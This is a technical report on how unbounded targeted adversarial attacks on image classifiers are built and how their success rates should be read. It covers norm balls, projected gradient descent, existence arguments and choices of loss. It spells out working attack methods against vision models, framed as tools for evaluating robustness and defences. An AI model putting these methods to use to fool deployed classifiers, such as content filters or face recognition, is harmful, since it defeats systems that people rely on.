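# Unbounded targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers: how they are built and how to read their success rates

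## Targeted attacks and the usual limit on image changes

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial attack changes the picture so that the classifier returns a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand and succeeds only if the classifier returns that label. Most research on these attacks also caps how much the picture may differ from the original. An unbounded attack lets the attacker change the picture as much as needed, provided the result is still a valid image. Nearly all of the vocabulary and most of the algorithms come from capped attacks, so this section covers those first.

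### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives a colour image of height H and width W as a list of d = 3HW numbers, one for each of the three colour channels at each pixel. The image is therefore a point in d-dimensional space. Images in CIFAR-10, a common test set with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so d is 3,072. For 224 by 224 images, a common size for networks trained on ImageNet, d is 150,528. Every image lies in the pixel box, the set of points whose coordinates are all between 0 and 1.

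The classifier itself is a function f from the pixel box to K scores, one per class, and its predicted class is the one with the highest score. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use this formulation, and it suits most attacks. In a neural network the raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

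$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Cross-entropy measures how badly the probabilities fit a given class k. It equals −ln p_k, which is close to 0 when the classifier is nearly certain of class k and grows without limit as p_k approaches 0.

Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a photograph of a cat. An attacker who wants the label "truck" alters some pixels, which changes the logits as follows.

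| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logits before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities before | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logits after | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Probabilities after | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The cross-entropy for "truck" falls from 2.41 to 0.24, while the cross-entropy for "cat" rises from 0.41 to 2.24. An attack can try to lower the first or raise the second. Either way, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each of the d pixel values, how fast the loss would change if that value went up slightly. The attacker uses the gradient to change the picture and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to change the weights.

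### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines adversarial examples as inputs designed specifically to make a machine learning system produce erroneous outputs. An output is erroneous only if it differs from the right answer, so whether a changed image fits the definition depends on what it shows after the change.

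An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any class except the true class y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a chosen wrong class t. The same rule applies to *black-box* attacks, in which the attacker can query the model but not inspect it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), for example, counts an image classified as some third class as a failure. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the targeted goal is harder in theory. In practice, Carlini and colleagues point out that targeting each wrong class in turn can beat a single untargeted run, because many untargeted attacks lower the confidence in the right class while targeted ones raise the confidence in another, and these two operations are not exact inverses.

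Attackers also differ in what they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its architecture, weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the image against a substitute model, then tries it on the real one, which works surprisingly often. Some attackers can query the model for its score on every class. In a hard-label attack, which many papers call "decision-based", the attacker gets only the winning class. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel et al., 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, an early hard-label method that moves along the border between two classes. It found changes about as small as those found by gradient-based attacks, but needed many more iterations.

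Carlini and colleagues give advice only on white-box tests, in which the attacker knows everything about the defence. A defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

### Measuring the change

Let δ be the difference between the changed image and the original. Three measures of its size dominate the literature:

- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
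- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number.
- The L0 norm is how many numbers changed at all. (It is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, but everyone calls it one.)

If an attack changes the three numbers in a toy image by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the change has an L2 norm of 0.05, an L-infinity norm of 0.04 and an L0 norm of 2.

A norm ball is the set of all images within a fixed distance ε of the original. It is round under L2 and a cube under L-infinity, and the same ε allows very different changes under each. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which compares networks with the visual system, sets ε at 3/255 for L-infinity and at 5 for L2 on 224 by 224 pictures, and treats these limits as roughly equivalent. If all 150,528 values in a picture move by 3/255, the L2 distance is about 4.6, which the paper rounds to 5. But an attacker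 can also stay within the L2 limit by turning eight pixels from pure black to pure white, which gives a distance of 4.9. L2 therefore assigns nearly the same size to a faint haze over the whole picture and a handful of bright specks.

### The bounded problem and projected gradient descent

With these pieces, the usual targeted attack is a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

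Here L is a loss such as cross-entropy, and the second condition keeps x+δ within the valid pixel range. The untargeted version maximises L(f(x+δ), y) under the same conditions.

The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of size ε using only the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects after each one:

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\left(x^{i} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{i}),\, t)\big)\right)$$

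The minus sign moves the image toward the target class; an untargeted attacker uses the true class and a plus sign. The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any image outside the allowed region back into it. For L-infinity, this means clipping each number separately. For L2, the attacker shrinks the whole change δ until its length is ε, then clips the pixels to valid values.

With a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and a step of 2/255, a pixel that starts at 0.500 reaches 0.531 after four steps if the gradient keeps the same sign. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, so the projection returns it to 0.531. After that, the attack can make progress only by changing other pixels or reversing this one. A pixel that starts at 0.990 stops at 1, the maximum pixel value, before it uses the full budget.

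*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the main argument for trusting this procedure. The loss surface has many separate peaks, so a gradient method could easily stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues ran untargeted PGD from 100,000 random starting points inside the ball around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their evidence comes from searches inside a small ball, on particular networks and two small-image datasets, so it may not carry over to a search with no ball.

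*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) nonetheless describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still defines the attacker's problem as a search within an ε-ball.

### The attack success rate

The usual summary of such an experiment is the attack success rate, the share of attempted images on which the attack met its goal. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines this rate separately for targeted and untargeted attacks. For a targeted attack, it is the number of images that the classifier assigns to their target classes after the attack, divided by the number of all test images. For an untargeted attack, the divisor is the number of images that the classifier got right before the attack, since the rest were already misclassified.

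Under a norm limit the rate depends on ε. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, make this explicit:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d_x \le \epsilon}{\text{number of images}}$$

where d_x is the distance at which the attack succeeded on image x. If an attack on four images succeeds at L2 distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 8, its success rate is 50% at ε = 1, 75% at ε = 2 and 100% at ε = 8. A bare "75%" means little until the reader knows the budget. Papers still commonly compare attacks at fixed budgets: *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), for instance, reports untargeted success rates on ImageNet at an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and an L2 limit of 5.

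### Why researchers adopted the ball

The first reason for the limit is to keep the true label unchanged. If a picture of a cat changes very little, it is still a picture of a cat, and a classifier that now answers "truck" has made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues state that the definition rests on the assumption that small changes under the chosen measure do not alter the true class. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, finds the same assumption implicit in the evaluations it surveys. The assumption saves a lot of labour because nobody has to look at thousands of altered pictures and decide what each one shows.

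The other reason is that a ball of fixed radius ε lets an experiment refute a claim of robustness. Without any restriction, an attacker could swap the cat for a photograph of a truck, and no defence should be expected to stop that. Mądry and colleagues built their training method on the ball, choosing the weights that minimise the worst loss anywhere in it. A small worst-case loss would then mean that no permitted change fools the network. A shared ε also lets different groups compare their results, which is why, as *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) recounts, many benchmarks and competitions settled on success rates under a distance threshold.

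Defenders of the norm limit make only modest claims for it. Mądry and colleagues call for more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity. Carlini and colleagues, a group that includes Mądry, describe the norm-limited setting as "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They still consider it a useful exercise because a model that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, although robustness within the limit does not guarantee robustness beyond it.

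There is also no natural value for ε. Any single value is a convention, and how well the label-preserving assumption holds depends on how well that value suits the dataset. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read MNIST's handwritten digits under L-infinity noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences against the same attack could change with ε.

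### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Several groups of researchers have dropped the ball, for different purposes, and their terms overlap badly.

Some authors use "unbounded" to mean that the attacker has no distortion limit. An unbounded version of PGD keeps the gradient steps but drops the projection into the ball, so the only remaining constraint is that pixel values stay in their valid range. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the word this way in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), where they propose a test of the attack. They argue that an attack with unlimited distortion should succeed every time on any classifier, so a success rate below 100% means that the attack needs improving.

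Others use "unbounded" for attacks that search for the smallest change that succeeds. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, contrast these "unbounded attacks" with "bounded attacks" such as PGD. Distance matters as much in these attacks as in bounded ones, but the attacker minimises it instead of keeping it under a fixed limit, so it can differ between images. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025), a study of mobile-network software, likewise lists the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best-known method of this family, as "norm-unbounded". Cinà and colleagues call the same family "MinNorm", and Dong and colleagues speak of an "optimized" perturbation, but "minimum-distance attack" is the clearest name.

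An "unrestricted" attack usually has a different constraint. The attacker may change the pixels a lot, but a person must still see the original class in the image. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for checking such attacks with human judges, includes this condition in its definition, and *NatADiff* (2025) calls much the same idea "unconstrained". But the term is not used consistently. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) applies "unrestricted" to attackers who may replace the original image altogether. *SCOOTER* excludes this case from its definition because there is no original to compare with.

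From here on, this report mainly covers attacks with no fixed distance limit, including those that take gradient steps without projection and those that search for the nearest successful image. It calls both kinds "unbounded" and uses "unrestricted" only for attacks whose limit is on meaning or natural appearance. The distinction matters for reading results because an unrestricted attack has to preserve what the picture shows, while an unbounded attack on a picture of a cat can count as a success even if the result no longer shows a cat.

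## What still limits an attack when the norm ball is removed

The paper that first reported adversarial examples in deep networks did not use a norm ball. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

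Here C(x) is the class the model outputs for image x. The attacker wants a small perturbation δ, but its norm has no set limit. The only conditions are that the model gives x + δ the target label and that every pixel of x + δ stays within the valid range. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls the second condition a "box constraint", a term from optimisation.

### How large the pixel box is

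The pixel box is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The largest L2 distance between two images in it is √d, the distance between opposite corners such as the all-black and all-white images. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, an attacker who changes every value by the full amount moves the image an L2 distance of only (8/255)√d.

| | CIFAR-10 image | 224 by 224 colour image |
| --- | --- | --- |
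| Values per image (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Largest L2 distance in the pixel box | 55.4 | 388 |
| Largest L2 distance within an L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

The maximum distance an attack can move an image depends on the image's starting values, and it reaches the full 388 only when every value is exactly 0 or 1. A pixel value of 0.3 can change by at most 0.7. From a uniform mid-grey image, where every value is 0.5, the farthest valid image is 194 away.

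Real photographs with different labels are much closer together than the corners of the pixel box, but still farther apart than the usual norm ball lets an attacker move. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that the closest two images with different labels in a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images were 3.61 apart in L2, about twice the 1.74 in the table. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives the L-infinity distance between the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes as 0.212, about seven times the usual limit of 0.031. A bounded attacker therefore cannot turn one of these images into another with a different label, but an attacker free to use the whole pixel box can.

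### Why a solution exists for every starting image

If the model assigns some valid image z to the target class t, the attacker can set δ = z − x. The changed image x + δ is then z, so the attack has a solution.

The starting image x plays no part in this argument, so one z serves for all of them. Take an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. One correctly classified photograph per class is enough to prove that a targeted attack from any image to any class has a solution, and an ordinary accuracy test will usually supply those photographs. This is why Carlini and colleagues expect any unbounded attack to reach 100% success eventually, "even if only by switching the input" to a real member of the other class. (Real attacks can still miss solutions that exist, because a gradient describes the model only near the current image.)

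The same z also gives an upper bound on the smallest distance. Consider the images on the straight line from x to z:

$$x_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda z, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Each pixel of such a blend lies between two valid values, so the line stays in the pixel box. The model outputs t at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0, so the label must change to t somewhere in between. A binary search can find such a point. Suppose the original shows a cat and z is a truck 15 units away. If the model outputs "truck" at the midpoint, 7.5 units from the cat, the search continues in the half nearer the cat. If it then outputs "cat" at 3.75 units, the search continues between 3.75 and 7.5. Ten tests narrow the interval to about 0.015 units.

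If the search ends at a distance of 6, the nearest image that the model classifies as a truck is at most 6 away. It may be much closer in another direction. It may also be closer on the same line, because a line can enter and leave the truck region several times and the binary search finds only one crossing.

Hard-label attacks use this construction as their first step. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* assumes the attacker knows at least one successful change, "however large", and starts a targeted run from any image the model assigns to the target class. The choice of z affects how tight the bound is. The later hard-label attack in *CGBA* (2023) tries several images of the target class and keeps the direction with the nearest boundary point, whereas earlier attacks of its kind picked one image at random. Trying a few extra images improved the attack significantly.

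An attack that searches for a small change rarely comes near the bounds that remain once the norm ball is removed. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) started each targeted run from the closest image that the model assigned to the target class. They ran a binary search of at most ten steps, then used gradients to follow the class boundary toward the original image. Over 1,000 validation images per model, the median L2 distance was 0.40 for an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 1.16 for a CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Those distances are about 0.1% and 2% of the diagonals of the respective pixel boxes.

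The existence argument has one exception, a class that the model never outputs. If the final layer always scores some other class above "truck", no arrangement of pixels will produce "truck", and even a perfect targeted attack will fail every time. The extreme case is a program that answers "cat" to every image. Nobody can make it misclassify a cat, so it is a counterexample to the statement in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that any classifier should have 0% robustness under unbounded distortion. The statement holds for models that output every class somewhere in the pixel box, which include nearly all classifiers worth attacking. A targeted attack can also be impossible when the attacker requires more than the label, such as a larger lead over the other classes than any valid image produces.

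*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) addresses a version of this exception in the rules of its proposed contest between attackers and defenders. A model may answer "bird" or "bicycle", or it may abstain. A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the rules also require 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary images.

### The grey-image argument

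Carlini and colleagues use a different argument to show that some claims of robustness can't be true. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every test image into the same uniform grey picture. The model has to give that picture one label, which is correct only for the images that originally belonged to that class. In a balanced ten-class test set, those are a tenth of the images, so no classifier can beat random guessing against this attacker.

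*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) finds the same limit for two-class problems. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can move any two samples to the same point, so a classifier's accuracy under attack can't exceed 50%.

A much smaller budget may be enough to make two particular images identical. If their L-infinity distance is D, an attacker can change both into their midpoint with a budget of D/2. The closest pair of differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images is 0.212 apart, so a budget of 0.106 could make them identical. The usual budget of 0.031 is too small to do this for any such pair, so this kind of overlap does not explain why models fail at that budget.

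The grey image also doesn't guarantee that an attacker can reach a chosen target at 0.5. It has only one label, and if that label is "cat", it doesn't help an attacker who wants "truck". The rest of the ball doesn't guarantee a truck either, because a black pixel can rise only to 0.5 and a white one can fall only to 0.5. For example, if a classifier outputs "truck" only when the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.6, and that pixel starts out black, every attack targeting "truck" within 0.5 fails, even though the model's accuracy against an untargeted attacker is no better than chance. Guaranteeing success for every starting image and every class the model can output requires an L-infinity budget of 1, at which the ball contains the whole pixel box.

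Much smaller budgets usually suffice in practice. Brendel and colleagues measured a median L2 distance of 0.40 on ResNet-50, so for at least half of the images, no pixel value had to change by more than 0.40. But this result is for one model, and it does not follow from the grey-image argument.

Hard-label attacks start untargeted and targeted runs differently for the same reason. The Boundary Attack starts an untargeted run from random noise, since almost any meaningless picture will get a label other than the right one. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) calls it "almost impossible" to reach a specific label by adding random noise, so its targeted attack starts from a real image of the target class.

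### Why researchers remove the ball anyway

The obvious objection to an unconstrained attack is that the attacker can replace the picture. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a photograph of a fallen stop sign. Knocking a sign down takes less effort than designing a subtle sticker, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and would "trick" the model every time. How much the objection matters depends on why the researcher removed the norm ball.

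#### To measure the smallest change

A minimum-distance attack can return a distance for every image. Carlini and colleagues define the matching measure of robustness as the average (or median) over test images of

$$\min_{x' \,:\, C(x') = t} \mathcal{D}(x, x')$$

where 𝒟 is the chosen distance. The existence argument guarantees that there is something to minimise over.

Szegedy and colleagues showed why the distance is informative. They attacked several small networks trained on MNIST until each one's accuracy on the training images fell to 0%, so the success rate was the same for all of them. The average distortion required, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. A model that is harder to attack can still be much less accurate. The linear classifier that required 0.14 had a very strong penalty on its weights and a test error of 20%, while the network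 that required 0.058 had a test error of 1.64%.

Letting the attack replace the original image with a photograph of a truck does not harm this measurement, because a competent search will normally find an image closer to the original.

#### To test the attack

Here the objection is what justifies expecting a 100% success rate: replacement is always available, unless the model never outputs the target class.

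*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports such a test for a new defence, using untargeted PGD with 20 steps. The model's accuracy was 43.65% at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255. It was also 0% at 255/255, where the ball covers the whole pixel box. Accuracy reached zero at about half the budget needed to turn every image grey. Turning every image grey would by itself have left accuracy at about 10% on a balanced ten-class test.

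This check and four others are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that its defence does not obscure the gradients an attacker relies on. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network. That defence passes all five checks but is still vulnerable to an attacker who estimates the gradient over many draws of the noise. If an unbounded attack fails to reach 100% success, that is good evidence that something is wrong with the attack, but an attack that does reach 100% may still be weak at small distances.

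#### To see what a model takes for a class

If an attacker keeps raising the target score and nothing holds the image near the original, the image increasingly reflects what the model responds to, and the results vary a lot between models. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* notes that modern robust classifiers can produce high-quality images of their target classes, while Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks confidently labelled unrecognisable images.

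For this purpose, swapping in a photograph of a truck would defeat the point. It would satisfy the success criterion, but the truck would come from the attacker's files, and the researcher would learn only that the model recognises that photograph. The attack has to build the image from the model's own gradients or scores, and the researcher has to look at it. (Whether the image really shows the target class is a separate matter.)

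#### To study attackers who do not care about small norms

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit, from the tightest limit to none.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A change nobody can detect | The authors found no compelling case |
| Any change that keeps the content | A pirated boxing match that evades a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds like a real input | A voicemail that gives a voice assistant a hidden command |
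| Anything that carries a required content | Spam that must still deliver its advertisement |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

These limits can allow changes that a small norm ball would rule out. Viewers of the boxing match, for example, will put up with cropping or a large border, which can change nearly every pixel value. Gilmer and colleagues tried such attacks on an MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. When they changed only background pixels and left the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. When they drew random lines across the image, they found an error after a median of six queries.

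But an attack limited only by the pixel box fits only the attacker in the last row of the table. It allows too much for the other attackers, and the replacement objection is serious in their case. Without the norm ball, a changed image can't be assumed to keep the label of its original, so a person has to look at it.

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, faced this problem in a contest with about a hundred teams. They added a measure of perceptual distance to the automatic score to stop contestants from submitting other pictures found online, which would have given a high but "meaningless" success rate. In the final round, five people compared each successful image with its original, and a majority decided whether the meaning had survived. The ranking changed a good deal as a result. One team had success rates of 95.14% and 80.0%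 in the first two rounds and finished fourth. Another had 46.08% and 76.04% but made better-looking images and finished second.

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which an attacker may submit any picture, not just a modified version of a given image. The attacker wins if every human judge agrees that the picture clearly shows a bird while the model confidently classifies it as a bicycle, or the reverse. A real photograph of a bicycle doesn't win, because "bicycle" is then the correct label.

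## Building the attack with gradient steps toward the target

A photograph of a truck proves that a targeted attack on a picture of a cat has a solution, but the attacker still needs a way to reach one by changing the cat's pixels. The simplest method is targeted PGD without the projection. Gomes (2022) builds an unbounded attack this way in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. The untargeted version reduced the accuracy of 24 of 25 CIFAR-10 models to 0%.

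### The algorithm

The attacker chooses an image x, a target class t, a step size α and a maximum number of steps T, then proceeds as follows.

1. Start from x⁰ = x, or from x plus a little random noise.
2. Run the model on the current image xⁱ and compute a loss that falls as the target class gains on the others.
3. Compute the gradient g of that loss with respect to the pixels.
4. Step against the gradient: x′ = xⁱ − α·sign(g), or x′ = xⁱ − α·g.
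5. **Bounded attacks only:** project x′ into the norm ball around x.
6. Clip every value of x′ to between 0 and 1. The result is xⁱ⁺¹.
7. Run the model on xⁱ⁺¹. Stop if the image passes the success test or if this was step T. Otherwise go back to step 2.
8. Round the final image to 8-bit pixel values and test it again.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, combine the projection and the clipping in one formula. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

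$$x^{i+1} = \min\{1,\; x+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\epsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

Without the ball, the two terms containing ε disappear, leaving min{1, max{0, x′}}. The two formulas agree when ε = 1, so setting ε to 1 in existing L-infinity code makes the attack unbounded.

But other settings in such code often depend on ε. PGD commonly starts by adding random noise between −ε and ε to each value, and with ε = 1, adding this noise and clipping the result sets about half of all values to 0 or 1. A step size defined as a fraction of ε also changes with ε, and is unusable if the code sets ε to infinity. An unbounded run therefore needs its own starting noise and step size.

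The target can be any class the model does not already output for x. Kurakin and his co-authors used the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for the original image. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, whereas targeting the least likely class usually produces a more striking error, such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane.

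### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels and a classifier has two classes. The first class's logit is four times the first pixel's value, and the second class's logit is four times the second pixel's value. The image starts at (0.8, 0.3), so the model outputs the first class, and the attacker wants the second. Lowering the first pixel and raising the second both help. The signs of the gradient never change, so every signed step of 0.1 takes 0.1 from the first pixel and adds 0.1 to the second.

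| Step | Image | Logits | Probability of target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.8, 0.3) | (3.2, 1.2) | 0.12 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.4) | (2.8, 1.6) | 0.23 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.5) | (2.4, 2.0) | 0.40 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.6) | (2.0, 2.4) | 0.60 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.7) | (1.6, 2.8) | 0.77 |
| 8 | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | 0.98 |

The attack succeeds at step three.

With an added L-infinity ball of radius 0.2, the first pixel can't go below 0.6 and the second can't rise above 0.5. The third step still produces (0.5, 0.6), but the projection returns the image to (0.6, 0.5), and the same happens at every later step. The bounded attack fails, as would any other attack restricted to this ball, because no image in it has a second pixel brighter than the first.

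An unbounded attack with no stopping rule continues past (0.5, 0.6) and reaches the corner (0, 1) at step eight. By then the image has moved an L2 distance of 1.06, compared with 0.42 at the first success. Both images count as one success each. (The class boundary is only 0.35 away, at (0.55, 0.55), but this algorithm makes no attempt to find the nearest successful image.)

### The gradient of targeted cross-entropy

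In a real network the attacker has to compute which way each pixel should move, and this depends on the loss. Write z_k for the logit of class k. From the softmax formula, the targeted cross-entropy is

$$L = -\ln p_t = -z_t + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term contributes −1 to the derivative with respect to z_t and nothing to the others. Differentiating the second term with respect to z_k gives e^{z_k} divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p_k. Therefore

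$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. The gradient is the list of probabilities minus a "one-hot" list, which has a 1 at the target and zeros elsewhere. For untargeted cross-entropy, which the attacker raises, the 1 is at the true class y.

The table compares the two gradients for an image of a cat that an attacker wants the model to classify as a truck. The logits are (2, 1, 0) in the first case and (20, 0, 0) in the second, where the model gives "cat" a probability very close to 1.

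| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities, logits (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Targeted gradient | 0.67 | 0.24 | −0.91 |
| Untargeted gradient | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probabilities, logits (20, 0, 0) | almost 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Targeted gradient | almost 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | almost −1 |
| Untargeted gradient | −4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The targeted gradient is strongest when the target's probability is very low, whereas the untargeted gradient almost disappears when the correct class has a probability close to 1. If the correct class is "cat" and its logit exceeds every other by more than about 104, the other probabilities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the computed untargeted gradient is exactly zero.

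Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its untargeted cross-entropy gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which can't change the top-scoring class, the same attack estimated the model's robustness much more accurately.

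To get from logits to pixels, the attacker applies the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=t]\big)\, \nabla_x z_k$$

When a model is nearly certain of class y, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss for target class t is approximately the gradient of the logit z_y minus the gradient of the logit z_t. A strong loss gradient at the logits therefore helps only if the logits respond to small pixel changes, and some models mask that response.

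The targeted gradient also shrinks, but only once the target's logit is well above the others. Under cross-entropy, the target's lead in logits grows quickly at first, then levels off as the probabilities of the other classes approach zero. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) studies this effect because a large lead helps an image fool other models.

### Losses that use the logit margin

An alternative is to minimise the gap between the strongest rival class and the target directly:

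$$L = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The confidence margin κ is how far the attacker wants the target's logit to exceed the largest other logit. Until the gap reaches κ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is +1 for the largest other logit, −1 for the target's and 0 for the rest, however confident the model is. After that, the gradient is zero.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compares seven losses in a minimum-distance attack on 1,000 random MNIST test cases. With random targets, cross-entropy and the logit margin succeeded every time. The same margin computed on probabilities succeeded 44% of the time, and a loss that only pushed the target probability up to 0.5 succeeded 55% of the time.

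Much of the difference comes from the derivative of p_t with respect to z_t, which is p_t(1 − p_t). This is close to zero when the target is very unlikely, so a loss on the raw probability starts with almost no gradient. Taking the logarithm divides the derivative by p_t, which removes the problem. The paper also attributes cross-entropy's larger distortions (an average L2 distance of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit margin) to a "tiny" initial gradient, but this derivation doesn't support that explanation for −ln p_t.

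Both cross-entropy and the logit margin still depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein's Difference of Logits Ratio removes this dependence by dividing one difference between logits by another. Its targeted version, written so that the attacker minimises it, is

$$L = \frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

where π₁, π₃ and π₄ are the classes with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves L unchanged. Croce and Hein compared the untargeted losses on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. Using their own version of PGD, the models' average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with the ratio. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

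Another approach keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits first. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, start from an earlier loss that divides every logit by the gap between the top two. Logits of (20, 0, 0) become (1, 0, 0), which gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 and makes the untargeted gradient usable again. They derive a scaling factor that minimises the worst rounding error and report that it produces stronger attacks than the other losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also note that the logit margin ignores most of the logits and so may discard useful information.

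These comparisons mostly concern untargeted attacks confined to a norm ball. An unbounded targeted attacker who only needs the classifier to output the target label can reasonably start with cross-entropy, because its gradient is strong while the target class scores below another class. The margin loss is a better choice for an attacker who wants the target's score to exceed the others by a particular amount.

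### Signed or raw gradients

A signed step moves a pixel by α whether its gradient is 5 or one billionth, while a raw step moves it in proportion to the gradient. Signed steps suit attacks constrained to an L-infinity ball because, if the loss were linear, the best point in the ball would have every pixel at its limit. This argument doesn't apply to an unbounded attack, which has no such limit.

Signed steps still have a practical advantage. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that signed steps make rapid progress even when gradients are small, and that the targeted version almost always reaches its target class if it runs for enough steps. Raw gradients need much more tuning. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for signed steps, but from 1 to 30,000 and beyond for raw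 steps, because the gradient with respect to the pixels is so small. An attacker who switches from signed to raw steps and keeps α at 0.01 may barely change the image.

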